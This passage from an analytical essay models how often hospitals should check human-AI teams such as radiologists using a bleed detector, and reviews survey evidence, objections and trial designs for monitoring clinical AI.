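| Radiologists reading head CT | 0.5 | €900,000 | €5,000 | 8 weeks |
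| An automated count of the scans a detector flags | 2 | €200,000 | €2 | About a day |

The clerks will probably have new software within seven years, so a full assessment before launch may be the only one they need. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a broad review, argues that oversight should be in proportion to clinical risk. It suggests that administrative tasks might need only an audit afterwards, while diagnosis and treatment need stronger controls beforehand.

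A short period of use can also make a second check unnecessary. Suppose a team has just passed a check and the hospital will use the AI for another *L* years. Without further checks, the expected harm is *rhL*²/2. One more check, halfway through, splits the period in two and reduces the harm to *rhL*²/4. The check is therefore worth its cost only if *rhL*²/4 is greater than *C*, or

*L* > 2√(*C*/(*rh*))

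In the first example, this comes to one year. If the hospital plans to replace its detector in eight months, it can skip the check, although that would be unwise if the detector's failures could kill someone.

Near-constant measurement is worthwhile when each extra measurement costs almost nothing, as when software counts the flags overnight. The cost of building the software matters when deciding whether to build it, but not how often to run it. A hospital with one scanner might decide that a monthly count by hand is good enough.

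Measuring continuously is also more practical. At 20 seeded AI errors a month, the hospital needs three months to collect 60, so it can't complete a check of that size every eight weeks, but it can update its alarm chart after each case.

### Imperfect checks and announced changes

Real checks miss things. Let *d* be the probability that a check detects a harmful change that is present. A change that escapes one check stays in place until a later one finds it, which on average takes 1/*d* checks. The average time unnoticed rises from *T*/2 to *T*(1/*d* − 1/2), and the best interval becomes

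*T* = √(2*C*/(*rh*)) ÷ √(2/*d* − 1)

If each check detects only half of the changes, the best interval in the first example falls from 8.5 months to 4.9, and the yearly cost rises from about €14,100 to €24,500. A perfect check would be equally good value at €15,000, three times the price of the weaker one. A hospital should find out what a better check would cost before it doubles the frequency of a weak one.

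This calculation also assumes that a check may catch a change that the previous one missed. But some checks cannot detect certain kinds of change. For example, an accuracy test on archived scans has a *d* of zero for skimming, however often the hospital repeats it.

So far the formula has treated changes as surprises, but the hospital knows about many of them in advance, such as software updates and new scanners. *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers*, an expert proposal, calls for "proportionate reassessment" after changes like these. A rough calculation can show what is proportionate. If an event has a probability *p* of causing a harmful change, and the next scheduled check is *t* years away, an extra check now is worth doing when

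*p* × *h* × *t* > *C*

Suppose one software update in five harms the team in the first example. If the next check is eight months away, the expected harm is 0.2 × €40,000 × 0.67, or about €5,300, which just justifies a full check now. If it is three months away, the expected harm is €2,000, which does not. The hospital could instead spend a few hundred euros running the old and new versions on archived scans and do the full check early only if their errors differ.

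The rate *r* may also be higher just after launch, while people are still forming habits. The drivers in the IIHS trials changed their behaviour within weeks. A hospital could therefore check its radiologists after one month and three months, then lengthen the interval if the results stay the same.

### What organisations do now

The most thorough recent survey of monitoring practice is *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published as NIST AI 800-4 by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency. For the survey, the agency's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three workshops in April and May 2025: one for 33 experts from federal agencies, one for 26 from outside government, and one for 157 members of a NIST consortium on AI. The researchers combined participants' comments with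 excerpts from 87 papers and sorted them into six kinds of monitoring: functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts.

Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature, and covered a wider range of problems than the other categories. Rao and colleagues suggest that monitoring human factors may be relatively underexplored. Participants wanted to know how to document "interpretive drift", meaning changes in users' behaviour as they work with an AI. They also thought that organisations paid too little attention to feedback between people and AI systems, and made too little use of the data their software already collects. One participant said that automated surveys are a poor substitute because most people ignore them and the unhappy ones reply.

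The document reports what experts said and does not test any monitoring method. Its definition of human factors monitoring does not quite fit overseers, because it covers whether the system is transparent to people and produces good output. The gaps the document lists under that heading include users' intentions, characteristics and behaviour, but it has no separate entry for whether overseers still catch the AI's errors.

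Rao and colleagues leave the right frequency open. Participants asked whether it should depend on the calendar, on events or on both, and one asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" The interval formula suggests using both, with scheduled checks to catch unannounced changes and extra checks when an event is likely enough to cause harm. The document also quotes a question about when to stop re-evaluating a model. By the reasoning above, the hospital can stop once the AI's remaining period of use is too short for another check to be worth its cost.

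Research on health care gives hospitals little help in estimating *r*. Most of the 140 studies that Strong and colleagues reviewed used short-term measures of task performance. In all, 121 studies reported favourable results, but by their own varied measures, and relatively few linked human-AI collaboration to patients' outcomes or to how well users calibrated their reliance. Only 57 measured trust explicitly, and 41 of those relied on self-reports. The studies often discussed accountability and patient safety, but rarely tested arrangements for either. A hospital could use this literature to plan a launch trial, but a single-session experiment cannot show how many harmful changes to expect each year.

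Data on how hospitals monitor AI after launch are patchy. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* cites a national sample in which 58.1% of US hospitals monitored AI after implementing it in 2024, mostly without continuous drift detection. The same passage calls 47.4% a majority, so the original survey would be a more reliable source than this summary.

*AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026), a short post by a doctor who runs a health AI company, describes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. None reported a formal mechanism for clinicians to continue overseeing the AI, though nearly all had involved doctors during development and testing. The post gives neither the review's title nor its authors, so readers can't easily check how the reviewers chose the studies or what they counted as formal oversight.

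The post's headline is stronger than this evidence supports. Hospitals may have had oversight that the studies did not describe. Even if the 12 studies were a random sample and reported everything, up to about 22% of all deployments could have formal oversight, by the same calculation used for tests with no failures.

Published guidance may help explain why studies leave this out. Evans (2026) examined 32 publications on developing and evaluating clinical decision support. Twenty-three recommended involving health professionals, covering most phases of the work, but none suggested involving them in preparing data or monitoring products after they go on sale. No reporting guideline required expert clinical input at any stage. Researchers could therefore follow such guidance fully when describing a deployment without mentioning who monitors the AI afterwards.

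### Objections to repeated checks

The more often a team is tested, the more likely it is to fail at least once by chance. If a team that has not changed has a 5% chance of failing each monthly test, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 46% (1 − 0.95^12). With six independent measures every month, that chance rises to about 98%. The COVID-19 tool's score varied enough that a hospital might have treated one poor stretch as the start of a decline.

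The hospital can guard against false alarms by collecting a second, fresh sample before it acts. Both samples would give a false alarm only 0.25% of the time, so 72 tests a year would produce a confirmed false alarm about once every five or six years. But if each sample detects a real decline 80% of the time, both will detect it only 64% of the time. Alarm charts are more efficient because they combine evidence from many cases. *High Time for Pathology AI* also recommends retraining a model only after finding the cause of a problem, not automatically after every shift.

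*C* should also include the cost of false alarms. If 7% of checks raise a false alarm and each alarm costs €20,000 to investigate, the average check costs €1,400 more. The best interval in the first example then rises from 8.5 months to 9.6.

Participants in the NIST workshops also raised Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less informative once people are under pressure to improve it. Suppose managers praise radiologists for catching seeded bleeds, and the radiologists start reporting a possible bleed whenever they have any doubt. Their catch rate for the AI's misses rises from 80% to 95%, which is less than one extra bleed a month. That rate doesn't count false alarms, which rise from 2% to 6% of the 450 clean scans each month, sending 18 more patients for follow-up they don't need.

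The hospital can reduce this problem by reporting false alarms alongside the catch rate, keeping both out of pay and promotion decisions, and comparing results on seeded cases with blind second readings. These steps don't remove the pressure entirely, because people usually know what their managers care about.

Staff may reasonably object to surveillance, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge. The usual answer is to report results only for the department as a whole. That works badly at night, when only one radiologist may be on duty and could be identified from the results. Rao and colleagues cite a similar problem with AI agents, whose users can sometimes be identified from timestamps and activity details even when the records contain no names.

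Airlines deal with this through a trusted intermediary, often a representative of the pilots' union, who can connect a recording with a crew and talk to them in confidence. A radiology department could give that role to a senior doctor from another hospital. The department would still need an exception for a radiologist whose errors put patients in immediate danger, and staff should know about it before monitoring begins.

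Doctors are already short of time, as Toro-Tobon and his colleagues pointed out in the BMJ (2026), so the extra work is a serious objection. But that work is part of the cost of using the AI. In the first example, checks and unnoticed changes cost about €14,100 a year. If the AI's benefits are worth less than that, the hospital should stop using it. Skipping the checks would make the tool look cheaper because its failures would go undiscovered.

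Assessors who return every few months may also lose their independence. They get to know the staff, depend on the hospital for work, and may be reluctant to find fault with a team they approved last year. Workshop participants asked how far anyone could trust internal compliance monitoring, and noted that third-party evaluations were often one-off. Outsiders who test a team only once are less exposed to these pressures. The hospital can keep some of that independence by doing routine measurement itself and paying a different outside assessor each year to choose a random sample of cases and recalculate the results.

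Finally, a promise to monitor can become an excuse for weak testing before launch. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, examined every AI device the FDA had cleared up to early December 2025. Only 34 of the 1,357 were linked to registered prospective trials, and only 3 had studies of outcomes such as death, illness or readmission. Manufacturers may have done other, unregistered tests, but the registered trials give little reason to assume that problems will be few and that monitoring can catch them.

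The interval model supports this objection. A fault present at launch goes unnoticed for a full interval, twice the average for a fault that arises between checks. If there is a 30% chance of such a launch fault in the first example, a test that would find it avoids an expected €8,500 of harm (0.3 × €40,000 × 0.71). That is more than the test's €5,000 cost, even with another check due in 8.5 months. The launch test also provides the baseline that later checks need.

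A hospital's promise to monitor a tool is harder to break if its approval of the tool expires on a set date. If nobody has done the agreed check by then, the hospital switches the tool off until someone does. A manager who wants to cut the monitoring budget then has to justify losing the tool too.

### Does monitoring reduce harm?

There is little direct evidence that monitoring a human-AI team reduces harm. Of the 39 sources in the scoping review *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care*, a third were opinion papers or narrative reviews, and another third were simulations. A simulation can show how quickly a statistical method would detect a decline, but not whether a busy hospital would respond to the alarm or whether its response would help patients.

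The review found one guideline, which gave limited advice on measures and statistics. Most sources used familiar measures such as AUROC and sensitivity but gave few reasons for choosing them. Interest in the subject is growing, though. The review included almost four times as many sources from 2023 as from 2019.

The silent trial in Toronto is a good example of finding a fault through measurement. But it had no comparison group and took place before doctors used the model, so it can't show how many patients a continuing programme would protect.

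Aviation has more experience with routine monitoring. Airlines analyse recordings of ordinary flights to find problems such as unstable approaches, and use the results to change training and procedures. Flying has become much safer over the decades in which airlines adopted this practice, but aircraft, warning systems and training also improved, so we can't tell from the fall in accidents how much the monitoring contributed. An airline also has more control over its pilots' training than a hospital usually has over its radiologists'.

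A trial could provide better evidence. A health service could give the same detector to a set of hospitals and randomly assign half to run monthly seeded cases, with someone required to act on the results. The other hospitals would carry on as usual after the launch test. Independent readers who did not know which group a hospital was in would then look for missed bleeds in both groups.

Suppose the monitored hospitals miss 1% of bleeds and the others miss 2.5%. If every result were independent, an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the conventional 5% significance level would require about 1,200 bleeds in each group. Results from the same hospital tend to be similar, so the number needed is higher. With 600 bleeds per hospital and a within-hospital correlation of only 0.005, it rises to about 4,800 per group. That would take at least eight hospitals in each group for a year, and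 probably longer if habits change slowly.

The main expense would be establishing which scans really showed a bleed, since each hospital in the example reads 6,000 head scans a year. A national health service could afford this, and the hospitals that carried on as usual would provide measured values of *r* and *h* that others could use in the formula.
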